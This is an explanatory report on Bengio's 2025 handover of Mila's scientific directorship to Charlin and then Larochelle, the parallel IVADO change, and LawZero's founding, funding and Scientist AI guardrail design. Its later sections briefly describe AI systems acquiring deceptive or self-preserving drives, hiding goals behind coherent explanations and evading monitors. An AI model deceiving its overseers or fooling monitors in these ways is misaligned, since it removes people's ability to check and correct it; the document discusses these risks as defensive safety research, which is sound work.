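# The change of scientific director at Mila after Yoshua Bengio

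## Mila, the scientific director's job and Bengio's place in both

Mila is a large academic institute for artificial intelligence research in Montreal. On 28 March 2025 its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stepped down as scientific director and became scientific advisor. Laurent Charlin, a professor at the business school HEC Montréal, filled the post until 2 September, when Hugo Larochelle, who had led Google's AI laboratory in Montreal, took over.

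The change drew notice among people concerned with AI safety because Bengio is one of the best-known scientists to warn that humans could lose control of advanced AI. He had given that warning for about two years while holding Mila's top scientific post. *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director* (Hemmadi, 2025), published by the Canadian news site The Logic, reported that he stepped down to launch LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory, to work on the same cause. Mila (2025) quoted him as finding his new safety work "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of the job. His departure would give him more time for AI safety, though it might also weaken Mila's support for the field.

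### From one professor's laboratory to an institute

Bengio founded a research laboratory at the Université de Montréal in 1993. Mila gives the lab's original name as the Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs, or LISA. It was then briefly called the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, whose initials form "Mila". The lab worked on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and is the technique behind today's AI systems.

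In 2015 Mila was still a professor's laboratory, and if Bengio had left then, there would probably have been little to hand over. When the Centre de recherches mathématiques announced in *MILA* (2015) that it was taking in the group as one of its laboratories, it named only Bengio, a professor of computer science with two research chairs.

Two years later the Université de Montréal and McGill University created the present institute, with support from HEC Montréal and the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal. In the same year the federal government began its Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which works through three national institutes: Mila, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Mila says it became a non-profit in 2018. When it opened its own off-campus premises, Mila (2019) counted 35 professors. By then the Quebec government and CIFAR, the research organisation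 that runs the talent and research part of the federal strategy, had promised public money to the institute rather than to its founder. By April 2025 Mila counted more than 140 professors.

Mila has grown large, but it is not a university and grants no degrees. Its professors hold their posts at other institutions, of which there were more than ten by Mila's count in 2024. A student who wants to do a doctorate "at Mila" has to win admission to one of those universities and, separately, find a Mila professor willing to supervise. According to Mila's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a student's stipend typically comes out of the supervisor's own research funds. Mila provides shared computing infrastructure, desks, contact with companies, and a community of people working on related problems. Students of "core" members may use the computing infrastructure, but students of "associate" members may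 not.

A scientific director therefore has less power than the title suggests. The director cannot dismiss a McGill professor or tell one what to study, and Mila lists academic freedom among its values. The director can still persuade professors and has a say over what the institute holds in common. This matters for judging Bengio's influence, because he had no authority over professors' research to give up when he left.

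### Who runs what

When Bengio stepped down as scientific director in 2025, a separate president and CEO had run the organisation since May 2018. Mila (2018) named Valérie Pisano to that post on 3 May of that year, and she started on 21 May. Her background was in management rather than research. She had been chief talent officer of Cirque du Soleil, responsible for 3,500 employees and artists, and before that a consultant at McKinsey. She still held the post in October 2026, according to Mila's *News and Announcements*.

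The announcement of Pisano's arrival already gave Bengio's title as scientific director, but Mila (2018) announced his appointment to that post only on 16 May, together with the election of new board members. The appointment most likely formalized a role he already had as founder. From then on, his authority came at least partly from an office that a board could give to somebody else.

That board consists of university officers and business executives. Pierre Boivin, of the investment firm Claridge, chaired it in 2018 and still chaired it in August 2026, according to Mila's *Board of Directors*. Bengio was not a member then. He does not seem to have had a vote earlier either, since the same page listed both him and Pisano as observers in April 2024. It also listed his second job, as scientific director of IVADO, a Montreal university consortium for AI research.

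An executive committee sits below the board. In July 2025 Mila's *Leadership Team* consisted of Pisano, an executive vice president, vice-presidents for areas such as academic affairs and strategy, and two scientists, Charlin and Bengio. One of the vice-presidents, Benjamin Prud'homme, was in charge of "Policy, Safety and Global Affairs", so he managed full-time the subjects that outsiders most associate with Bengio.

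The scientific director's role is narrower. Mila (2025) describes two duties: chairing the Scientific Council, the body of Mila researchers that steers its research, and setting the strategic orientation of that research. Much of the daily work is coordination. According to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila's interim scientific director* (2025), Charlin would organise research activities with associate scientific co-directors, the Council, the faculty, the executive team and the board. These are presumably the "administrative obligations" that Bengio found hard to combine with safety research. They do not include payroll, contracts or the building. When Bengio stepped back, he had not run Mila day to day for almost seven years.

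The scientific director is still more than a figurehead. Larochelle, who now holds the post, signed the opening letter of Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* with Pisano and Boivin. As a founder and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Bengio surely had more influence in a council of professors than the job description gave him, though it is hard to tell how much more from an organisation chart.

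### Bengio's change of direction in 2023

For most of his career Bengio worked on making machines more intelligent, and thought this was clearly good. He also helped draft the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. At the time, he was concerned about harms like discrimination and autonomous weapons.

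Bengio explained his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted in August 2023. He had known the argument about loss of control for years, and had read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood its argument that a superhuman system whose aims differ from ours could be dangerous, but set the worry aside because he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", too remote for anyone to design safeguards for it.

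OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its mistakes. GPT-4 then showed progress at deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which he had considered the main ability missing. He suspected that this progress had required no new principle, only more computing power and more or better training. He had spent over two years on a different method for closing the same gap. Because scaling alone might already be closing it, and his own research might close it further, he revised his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

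That spring he signed the open letter that asked for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He started reading the safety literature and concluded that researchers, "myself included until now", were racing to build AI agents though nobody yet knew how to make them controllable. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that the adjustment took him all winter and much of the spring. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written in June 2023, he said he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

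Bengio later judged himself more harshly. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers, Bengio (2026) attributes his earlier calm to "motivated reasoning", saying he believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. In the 2023 essay, he had presented the long timetable mostly as an honest mistake, though he admitted to "somehow looking the other way". Both accounts are recollections, which people do reshape in retelling, but they agree on the trigger and the date.

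Bengio decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*. This research aims to prevent very large harms from advanced systems, including loss of human control. He kept his post at Mila at first. When his article "AI and Catastrophic Risk" came out in October 2023, the Journal of Democracy's *Yoshua Bengio* introduced him as Mila's founder and scientific director. For the next year and a half, his warnings were likely to appear alongside Mila's name.

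Mila's hundred or so other professors had their own posts and grants, and did not have to follow Bengio's change of mind. An outsider in 2024 could easily have mistaken Mila for a safety institute because its most famous member had become a safety researcher.

### What it would mean for Mila to depend on Bengio

Key-person dependence is the degree to which an organisation would lose money, people, direction or influence if one individual left. An institute can manage its accounts well without its founder and still lose access to ministers. It is therefore more useful to assess Mila's dependence on Bengio separately for administration, research direction, money and recruitment, and outside influence, and to identify what an observer would see if each were high.

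Bengio stayed at Mila after giving up the scientific director's job. He kept his seat on the Scientific Council, his core membership, his research chair (which CIFAR's programme funds) and dozens of graduate students, and he gained the advisor's title. If little changes at Mila after March 2025, the reason could be that the institute does not need him or that he is still there. A clear loss would be more informative than no loss, though it might also have other causes, such as the end of a government funding programme.

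If Mila's administration depended heavily on Bengio, the signs would appear quickly. The post would stay empty because no acceptable candidate wanted it, executives would leave soon after he did, or programmes would lapse because nobody was making decisions. Having an interim director for five months is weak evidence by itself, since the board had announced from the start that it would appoint one during its search. Given the 2018 arrangement, administration is where one should expect Mila to depend on him least.

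Mila's research direction may change once the main advocate of catastrophic-risk research no longer chairs the Council. The signs would be a move away from that research in Mila's stated priorities, programmes and appointments. Staff and budgets are better evidence than announcements, which are easy to make. Papers by Bengio and his students still carry Mila's name, so a count that includes them could make one professor's safety group look like a thriving programme across Mila. The other professors' work is a better measure.

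Mila's funding and recruitment could plausibly depend on Bengio, who attracts people as strongly as anyone in Canadian AI. Interviewees in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) said that the national network of institutes and chairs attracts researchers and students, and that top researchers then draw companies to the same cities. But they were describing the effect of a critical mass of people rather than of any one researcher, and federal money goes to organisations through formal agreements, which do not lapse when a professor changes jobs.

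Signs that Mila depended on Bengio would be funders declining to renew or sending their money to LawZero instead, professors leaving, and fewer people applying. All of these would appear with a delay. The federal strategy's funding for the three institutes' work with business ran to the 2025–26 fiscal year, so the first real decision about it came after the handover. Mila accepts supervision requests only between 15 October and 1 December, so the first requests after Bengio left the director's post came in the autumn of 2025. Because a doctorate takes four to five years, headcounts from that year mostly reflect choices people made while he was still director.

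**Outside influence.** Before March 2025, it was nearly impossible to tell whether governments and international bodies wanted Mila or Bengio, because inviting one meant inviting the other. Since then, the two have been partly separate. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, and in the autumn of 2026 the UN Security Council asked him to brief it on recent AI incidents. Pisano sits on the Canadian prime minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, according to Mila's *Valérie Pisano*. If Mila kept its place in Canadian policy while the international invitations went to Bengio, that would suggest Mila's international influence depended on him in a way that reorganising the institute could not easily change.

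## The handover, March to September 2025

Bengio gave up two scientific directorships in one week. IVADO announced on Tuesday 25 March 2025 that he would become its special advisor, and Mila made a very similar announcement that Friday. Each immediately named an interim director and opened a search for a permanent one. IVADO's search took five weeks and Mila's took just over five months.

### What Bengio gave up and what he kept

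Mila had prepared the change before announcing it. By 28 March a committee had recommended Charlin as interim director and the board had appointed him, in Mila's words, "effective today", so the job was never vacant. Mila did not say when Bengio first told the board he wanted to leave, but setting up a committee and agreeing on a candidate would normally take at least a few weeks.

Bengio said he stepped down because his safety work left too little time for the post's administrative duties. Neither he nor Mila mentioned LawZero, which he launched in June, but his reason is compatible with Hemmadi's report that he left to start it. LawZero had 15 researchers when it launched, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, so preparing it probably took up much of his spring.

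Official statements about departures are nearly always polite, so they are weak evidence that nobody quarrelled. Bengio's departure from IVADO's directorship in the same week is stronger evidence. IVADO has its own board and chief executive, and a dispute at Mila would not explain why he gave up both jobs. IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025) gives the same reason as Mila's announcement: he wanted more time for safety research and international AI policy.

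Bengio kept his core membership, his Scientific Council seat, his Canada CIFAR AI Chair and his graduate students, whom he supervises as a professor at the Université de Montréal. Mila could not take away the professorship, which gives him most of his daily contact with students. Mila did create the advisor's post for him, placing it "within the organization's leadership" but listing no duties, so his influence in that post depends largely on how often his colleagues ask for his advice. He clearly gave up the chair of the Council and the coordinating work that came with it.

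### Charlin's five months

Charlin had sat on Mila's Scientific Council since 2017, the year he joined HEC Montréal, and said he had been with the institute since its creation. He had a doctorate from the University of Toronto. HEC Montréal listed his fields as machine learning, recommender systems (which suggest films or products to users) and Bayesian statistics, but not safety.

His task was to "continue organizing" Mila's research until a permanent director arrived. An interim director with that brief has little reason to start new programmes or close old ones, particularly when his predecessor is still on the Council. If Mila's research did not change between March and August 2025, that would be weak evidence about how much the institute needed Bengio. Its research from September onward is a more useful basis for comparison.

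Mila and HEC Montréal, Charlin's employer, both announced his appointment on 28 March, and he served for 158 days. Deschamps (2025), in *Quebec AI institute Mila names Hugo Larochelle as scientific director*, a report for The Canadian Press, also puts the change in March. Some published accounts get the date wrong, including BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, which has Charlin taking over in May.

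The other error appeared in June, when The Decoder reported in its coverage of LawZero's launch that Bengio "plans to step down" from Mila's directorship, although he had done so about two months before. Even on his own website, *Main titles and distinctions* still listed him as Mila's scientific director in February 2026, while the biography on the same page correctly called him its scientific advisor. The March announcements settle the matter because the institutions that made the appointments issued them at the time.

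### The search for a successor

The board and the Scientific Council appointed a committee of seven to run the search, which gave Mila's researchers a part in choosing who would lead them. Bengio belonged to the Council, so he may have influenced who sat on the committee. Mila did not name the committee's members when it announced the result, and it is unclear what part, if any, Bengio had in the choice.

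The search committee was to first consider only members of Mila's own faculty, then look outside "if necessary". An outside search would suggest that Mila had trouble replacing Bengio from within, because it would mean that either none of the institute's 140 or so professors wanted the job or the committee thought none of them suitable.

Mila has not disclosed which phase led to Larochelle's appointment, and his previous position fits either. In July 2025 an earlier version of Mila's *Hugo Larochelle* listed him as a "Core Industry Member" and as an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal, a part-time or honorary post. He had also held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2018. The committee could have counted him as faculty on that basis, but his main job was at Google, and "members of Mila's faculty" more naturally means full-time professors.

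The external phase seems somewhat more likely, though the evidence is weak. IVADO considered only local professors and had its director in five weeks. Mila's search took much longer, as one would expect if a first round had failed, but Larochelle may simply have needed time to leave Google.

Even if the committee did choose an outsider, Larochelle already had close ties to Mila. He was a member, supervised students there, and had worked in the same city for almost nine years.

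### Hugo Larochelle

Larochelle took all three of his degrees at the Université de Montréal, and Bengio supervised his doctorate. From 2009 to 2011, he was a postdoctoral researcher under Geoffrey Hinton in the University of Toronto's machine learning group, according to Google Research's page *Hugo Larochelle*. Hinton is another founder of deep learning and, like Bengio, now warns about severe risks from AI. Larochelle then became a professor at the Université de Sherbrooke, east of Montreal.

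He also co-founded Whetlab, a machine learning startup that Twitter bought in 2015, and worked for a while in Twitter's machine learning group. In November 2016 he opened the Montreal office of Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI research units. He kept leading the Montreal team's research after Google merged Brain with the other unit, DeepMind, in April 2023.

Some of his early research anticipated methods that are now standard. In 2008 he worked with Bengio and others on denoising autoencoders, neural networks that learn by reconstructing clean data from a damaged copy. A second paper with Bengio that year was about getting a model to perform tasks for which it has seen no training examples, which researchers now call zero-shot learning. In 2011 he and Iain Murray published a model that predicts each part of its data from the parts before it. Today's chatbots generate text in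 the same general way, one piece at a time.

He therefore came to the job with a reputation of his own. CIFAR's *Hugo Larochelle* lists seven relevant publications, and Bengio co-wrote only the two from 2008. Larochelle has also served on the boards of the field's three main conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and co-founded a journal, Transactions on Machine Learning Research. The professors he now leads would probably have known him from that work even if Bengio had not taught him.

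Bengio had given up the post of scientific director to work on the dangers of AI. His successor, Hugo Larochelle, left Google partly because it had become less open. Larochelle said the company had grown more reluctant to publish its research and to work with universities, as Hemmadi reported in *Mila’s Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won’t* (2025). He thought this was understandable given the commercial competition, but saw a "misalignment" between the company's approach and his own interest in open scientific exchange.

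### What the new director does

According to Hemmadi, beyond the Council and research strategy, the director decides who may affiliate with the institute, encourages researchers to work together, helps with fundraising, and advises on programmes that turn research into startups.

Control over affiliation is probably the most important of these powers, because it lets a director help decide which professors belong to Mila. If a director admitted many safety researchers over five or ten years, Mila's work would shift towards safety without anybody ordering it. Affiliation decisions could also shift its work away from safety in the same way. Bengio no longer holds this power, though as a Council member he can still argue for particular people.

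Larochelle does not seem inclined to direct professors closely. He told BetaKit that managing a team of independent researchers at Google would inform his approach, and that his job was to "nudge" people in interesting directions.

Policymakers in Canada and abroad regularly ask Bengio for advice. This role was not a formal part of his job, so Mila could not pass it on to Larochelle with the position. Two months into the job, Larochelle told Hemmadi that he was getting more comfortable with interviews and with advising policymakers. "I'll go where I'm invited," he said.

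In November 2026, Mila's page *Hugo Larochelle* also listed him as scientific lead at Adaption Labs and as an adviser to two other startups, Tiptree Systems and Prizmal. Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes the company's approach as a bet on smaller models. Hooker has long argued for AI systems that need less computing power.

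Bengio had also held a second post, directing IVADO's research while directing Mila's. But IVADO is a university consortium, while Adaption Labs is a business that may want to hire Mila's graduates or work with its professors. A director who advises on startups and decides on affiliations could therefore face a conflict of interest. Mila discloses the role, which helps, but does not state in its profile of the new director how much time he gives it or what rules apply.

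### The same change at IVADO

IVADO brings together the Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal, McGill and Université Laval. Its main programme, R3AI, aims at "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI and is funded by the federal Canada First Research Excellence Fund. IVADO also had to replace Bengio, its first scientific director, who had largely shaped the programme.

Mila chose Aaron Courville as interim director. Courville is a professor in Bengio's department at the Université de Montréal and a founding member of Mila. He co-wrote the textbook *Deep Learning* with Bengio and Ian Goodfellow. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and had been IVADO's scientific advisor since 2022.

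Unlike Mila, IVADO published the terms of its search. Its *Call for Applications* (2025) limited candidates to full or associate professors at the five universities and gave them a little over two weeks, until 11 April, to apply. The committee was to have nine members: one representative from each university, three people from member organisations, and IVADO's chief executive. The director would serve a renewable four-year term and could continue teaching and doing research. The duties resembled those at Mila but placed more emphasis on grants, which the director was expected to apply for.

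As an adjunct professor, Larochelle could not have applied under these rules. Mila kept the option of an outside search, which widened its choice of candidates.

IVADO made Courville's appointment permanent on 30 April (IVADO, 2025), 36 days after announcing Bengio's move. Such a short window favours a candidate who already has the job, because few professors could have rearranged their commitments in two weeks. The result was not necessarily settled in advance, as Courville had advised the consortium for three years and was an obvious choice. He was still scientific director in September 2026.

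IVADO announced in March 2025 that Bengio would stay on its Scientific Committee and International Committee, help organise a series of events on large language models, and continue to co-lead its research group on AI safety and alignment. In September 2026 IVADO still listed him as special advisor and a member of the Scientific Committee.

Bengio co-led the safety group from early on, with Chris Pal of Polytechnique Montréal and Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal (IVADO, 2024). According to IVADO's *AI Safety and Alignment*, companies release language models much faster than researchers can study their safety, and the group wants to speed up that research. One of its aims is to identify harmful behaviour that arises when AI systems interact with people or with each other.

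Shared leadership was normal at IVADO, which had appointed 35 co-leaders for its ten research groups. The arrangement still means that two other professors have formal responsibility for the safety group if Bengio becomes too busy. One of them, Pal, gained influence across the consortium in March 2026, when he became interim co-scientific director for scientific and international activities (*Christopher Pal Appointed Interim Co-Scientific Director*, 2026). Pal mainly researches language models and generative modelling, so his promotion alone does not show that IVADO gave safety more weight.

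### Continuity and independence

The transition was easy because Bengio's departure was planned. Charlin could start the day Bengio stopped, and Larochelle could ask both of them how things worked. Bengio's students kept their supervisor, and anyone who had come to Montreal to work with him could still do so.

The institute has shown that it can fill the director's post, but it has not yet had to do without Bengio, who only partly left. His continued presence may also make it harder for Larochelle, his successor, to change course, for example by closing a programme that Bengio started. Larochelle now chairs a Council that includes Bengio, who founded the institute and supervised Larochelle's doctorate.

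This seems manageable. Bengio left because he wanted to spend less time on Mila's administration, so he has little motive to interfere in it, and he has another organisation to run. If he had wanted to keep control of Mila's research, it would have been much simpler to stay on as director.

Bengio trained Larochelle and has worked with him for more than 20 years. When Larochelle was appointed, Bengio said of their collaboration that he was "delighted to see it continue in a new form". Their trust makes cooperation easier, but it could also make Larochelle reluctant to disagree with Bengio.

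Larochelle learned how to build neural networks from Bengio, and finished his doctorate more than a decade before Bengio became alarmed about AI in 2023. Their shared background is therefore a reason to expect continuity in Mila's deep learning research, but much less of a reason to expect it in Mila's work on catastrophic risks.

In early remarks to BetaKit, Larochelle said he was "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought businesses were ready to adopt it widely. This suggests he was not Bengio's hand-picked disciple, since a disciple would probably have talked about the dangers first.

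A strong candidate with no link to Bengio would also have been hard to find. He had been training researchers in Montreal for over 30 years, and both institutions ended up with a close collaborator of his. This dependence on the founder is fairly healthy, because Mila drew on people he had helped to train, who have their own careers and opinions and can carry on without him.

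## LawZero and its ties to Mila

Bengio started work on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024, while he was still Mila's scientific director. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), he had realised warning the public was not enough and set out to build something that could curb AI's worst behaviour. Mila incubated the project, and LawZero launched as a separate nonprofit on 3 June 2025, 67 days after Bengio gave up the director's post.

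By December 2026 the Canadian and German governments had promised LawZero up to C$300 million, and it planned to open an office in Berlin. It had not yet demonstrated a working product. Yoshua Bengio, Mila's best-known safety researcher, leads LawZero. Mila does not run the organisation, although LawZero's staff still worked on the second floor of Mila's headquarters in July 2026.

### From incubation to launch

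The project had its own donors before it left Mila. LawZero (2025) names the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter that Bengio signed, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It also names the grant-makers Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Several of these donors had funded AI safety work for years. They were probably backing Bengio's plan rather than Mila, and they seem unlikely to have given as much to a similar project without him.

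Bengio became LawZero's president and scientific director within ten weeks of stepping down as scientific director of Mila. He has far more control at LawZero than he had at Mila, because the researchers there all work on a single system that follows his ideas.

Bengio now shares the presidency of LawZero with Sam Ramadori, who is also its executive director and used to run BrainBox AI, a Montreal building-management startup. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) gave Bengio's title as co-president and scientific director on 4 December 2026. The arrangement resembles his earlier one with Pisano at Mila and should spare him much of the administration.

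### How Scientist AI would work

Companies usually train a chatbot in two stages. They first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, which teaches it to write as people do. They then reward it for answers that human judges prefer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) warns that both stages of training could lead to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. People write about wanting things, deceiving each other and trying to stay alive, so a system that imitates their writing may pick up the same drives. Rewarding it for pleasing judges then favours answers that have the desired effect on people, whether or not they are true.

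LawZero wants to train a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, a user might ask how likely it is to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, given the city's past weather.

Bayes' rule defines the answer the Predictor should give. The calculation starts with a prior probability for every possible causal model of the world, higher for simpler models, and then reweights the models by how well they explain the training data, D. The Predictor's output Q(y | x) should approach P(y | x, D), the probability of y given x and D. No computer could do this calculation exactly, so the network learns an approximation. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor "honest", meaning that its answers depend only on the evidence and the prior, though they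 can still be wrong if the evidence is limited.

LawZero plans to label its data before training, because most human writing is not reliable enough to count as evidence for what it asserts. It would label direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The data would record that the company said this, without indicating whether it is true. Most of the data for Scientist AI would be records of what people claimed, so Patriquin's description of it as built on demonstrably true and false statements is a simplification.

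During training, the system has to explain those records. For each record that someone claimed X, it must consider several possible explanations, including that X is true, that the speaker was mistaken, or that the speaker was trying to sell something. If hundreds of unconnected people report a flood, the simplest explanation is usually that a flood happened.

Bengio and colleagues also cite the Flat Earth Society, whose website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Most other evidence contradicts this, so the Predictor should give the claim a probability near zero while still accepting that the society made it. A system that only learned to imitate people would repeat the claim wherever flat-earthers tend to make it.

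For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much as a chatbot writes out its reasoning. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several lines of argument. For example, a sketch of a proof can justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than a quick guess would. People can also read the statements to see what an answer is based on.

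LawZero's design also forbids rewarding the Predictor for what happens after it answers. A bank-failure forecaster rewarded whenever its forecasts came true could raise its score by publishing alarming forecasts that start bank runs. The Scientist AI design would avoid this by training the Predictor on a fixed dataset and choosing between versions only by how well they fit that data. Researchers could add the results of past forecasts to a later dataset, but only as ordinary evidence. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, or even of its own answers, but its training doesn't reward it for causing one effect rather than another.

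Because it can forecast effects, Scientist AI could check what another model is about to do. Say an AI agent proposes to install an update on a hospital's computers. The guardrail would ask the Predictor how likely a specified harm is, such as a serious outage, if the agent goes ahead, and how likely it is if the agent does nothing. It would block the action when:

log-odds(harm | action) − log-odds(harm | no action) ≥ α

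Here α is a threshold that people set in advance. If the risk of an outage is 0.1% without the update and 2% with it, the odds rise about 20-fold, or 3.0 on a natural-log scale, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the update.

This rule is cautious only if doing nothing is safe, and a hospital that never updates its computers also runs risks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

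People also have to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition good enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They say their definition can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it and nobody trains the Predictor to cause or avoid the harm.

### What the June 2026 paper proves and assumes

Bengio and colleagues published the paper in late June 2026. Its main result is about the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers.

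They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The theorem is then:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make such Predictors at most a thousand times more common, the risk would be no more than one in a million.

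The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The Predictor would have to underestimate the danger on just the right questions, consistently enough for a harmful plan to pass the guardrail's checks, while staying accurate on most others. Random errors would almost never form that pattern. They think C is small because nothing in the training rewards harmful results, so training would produce a dangerous Predictor only by coincidence.

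These arguments are plausible, but the numbers would be hard to measure. A randomly initialised network is almost never accurate enough to fall in the low-loss bands that matter most, so researchers cannot simply sample a million accurate networks and count the dangerous ones.

The result also assumes that nobody has rigged the dataset or the prior to steer the Predictor towards harm. It requires the labelling of facts and claims to work, but the paper gives only requirements for this and no finished algorithm. What the Predictor learns about truth in well-measured subjects must also apply to subjects where nearly all the evidence is what people say. Bengio and colleagues say experiments would have to confirm this last point.

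Several dangers fall outside the theorem, including mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, and inputs designed to fool the Predictor.

Leaving out such inputs is a large gap for LawZero's plans, because its first product is meant to be a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. An agent that has learned to evade monitors might describe its actions to make them look harmless. The paper also leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor for later. The theorem is about a Predictor that becomes dangerous on its own, so it gives only limited reassurance about a guardrail that isn't dangerous itself but could be deceived by a more capable system.

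#### Could the Predictor know more than it tells?

A serious objection to any safety plan that relies on an honest AI is that the system's answers may not match its internal estimates, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A Predictor might correctly estimate internally that an action is dangerous and still output a low probability of harm. Testing its answers on questions that people can check would then not show whether its other answers were honest.

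Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI has to put much of its reasoning into words. The Explainer generates the intermediate claims, the Predictor assigns each one a probability, and those probabilities feed into the final answer. An argument that looked reasonable but did not support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency. If the best explanation of some data involved a scheming agent, that explanation should appear in the written statements, where people could find it.

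They admit that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network may also contain information it never puts into words. In principle, it could develop a hidden goal-seeking process that gives coherent explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety. Their second reply is that such a process would still have to produce coordinated errors, which is very unlikely according to the theorem.

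The first reply is better because it gives inspectors something to check. The second relies on the same assumptions as the theorem. If hidden goal-seeking turned out to be a common by-product of training a very accurate predictor, C could be large and the bound would guarantee little.

For this reason, using Scientist AI as the only safeguard would be unwise. *AI Safety* treats it as one component among several and proposes supplementing its estimates with controls that are at least partly independent of it. If the Predictor were wrong about an action, one of these controls could still catch the mistake.

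Scientist AI was still a research project at the end of 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable book excerpt from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Money and staff

LawZero had raised about US$30 million when it launched. Be Giant gives the figure as $40 million, most likely the same sum in Canadian dollars. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 25 August 2025) reports a new grant for developing benchmarks and algorithms, and a total of more than US$35 million. LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant, and the increase since launch may include other gifts.

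Government support took longer. On 19 February 2026, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that LawZero could not yet say how much federal money it wanted.

A letter of intent usually records a plan to reach an agreement and does not itself oblige anyone to pay. The online news summary *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety* put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million, presumably Canadian, but relied on one unnamed source. In mid-July Ramadori was still seeking federal money to pay for growth and computing power, so the letter had evidently not settled the funding.

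In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists the kind of research LawZero does as a possible area for cooperation.

The Canadian and German governments made their commitment to LawZero on 16 September 2026, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal. LawZero (2026) announced "a commitment of up to $300M" in Canadian dollars from the two governments combined. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that LawZero had "secured" the full C$300 million, a little stronger than LawZero's own wording.

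The federal government has therefore gone from intending to fund LawZero to publicly committing to it, and the joint figure replaces the February rumour. That figure is a maximum, so LawZero may receive less. It is unclear how Canada and Germany will divide the cost, when they will pay, or what conditions they have attached. Even half of the maximum would be about three times what LawZero had raised by August 2025.

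LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger research team, the Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada, which it will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. The chipmaker NVIDIA had already donated some computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026). Computing is likely to be one of LawZero's largest costs because, in the paper's design, the Predictor does not start from an existing language model. LawZero would therefore have to pay for much of the early training that other safety groups avoid by adapting someone else's model.

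LawZero had just over 15 researchers in June 2025 and about 40 employees of all kinds in July 2026. Solomon said in February that LawZero was raising money to grow to more than 200. In July, Ramadori expected well over 300 employees eventually and about 100 within a year, which would require LawZero to hire faster than it did in its first year.

Taking so much public money is also in tension with one of LawZero's founding principles, which was to be a nonprofit insulated from market and government pressures. Two governments may soon provide most of its budget, and Solomon has described the investment as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity". A government that pays for national capacity may expect LawZero to build things in Canada, or to have something to show before an election. The risk seems acceptable, since philanthropy alone would probably not have paid for research on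 this scale, but two large public funders could put more pressure on LawZero than a dozen small donors.

### What still connects LawZero to Mila

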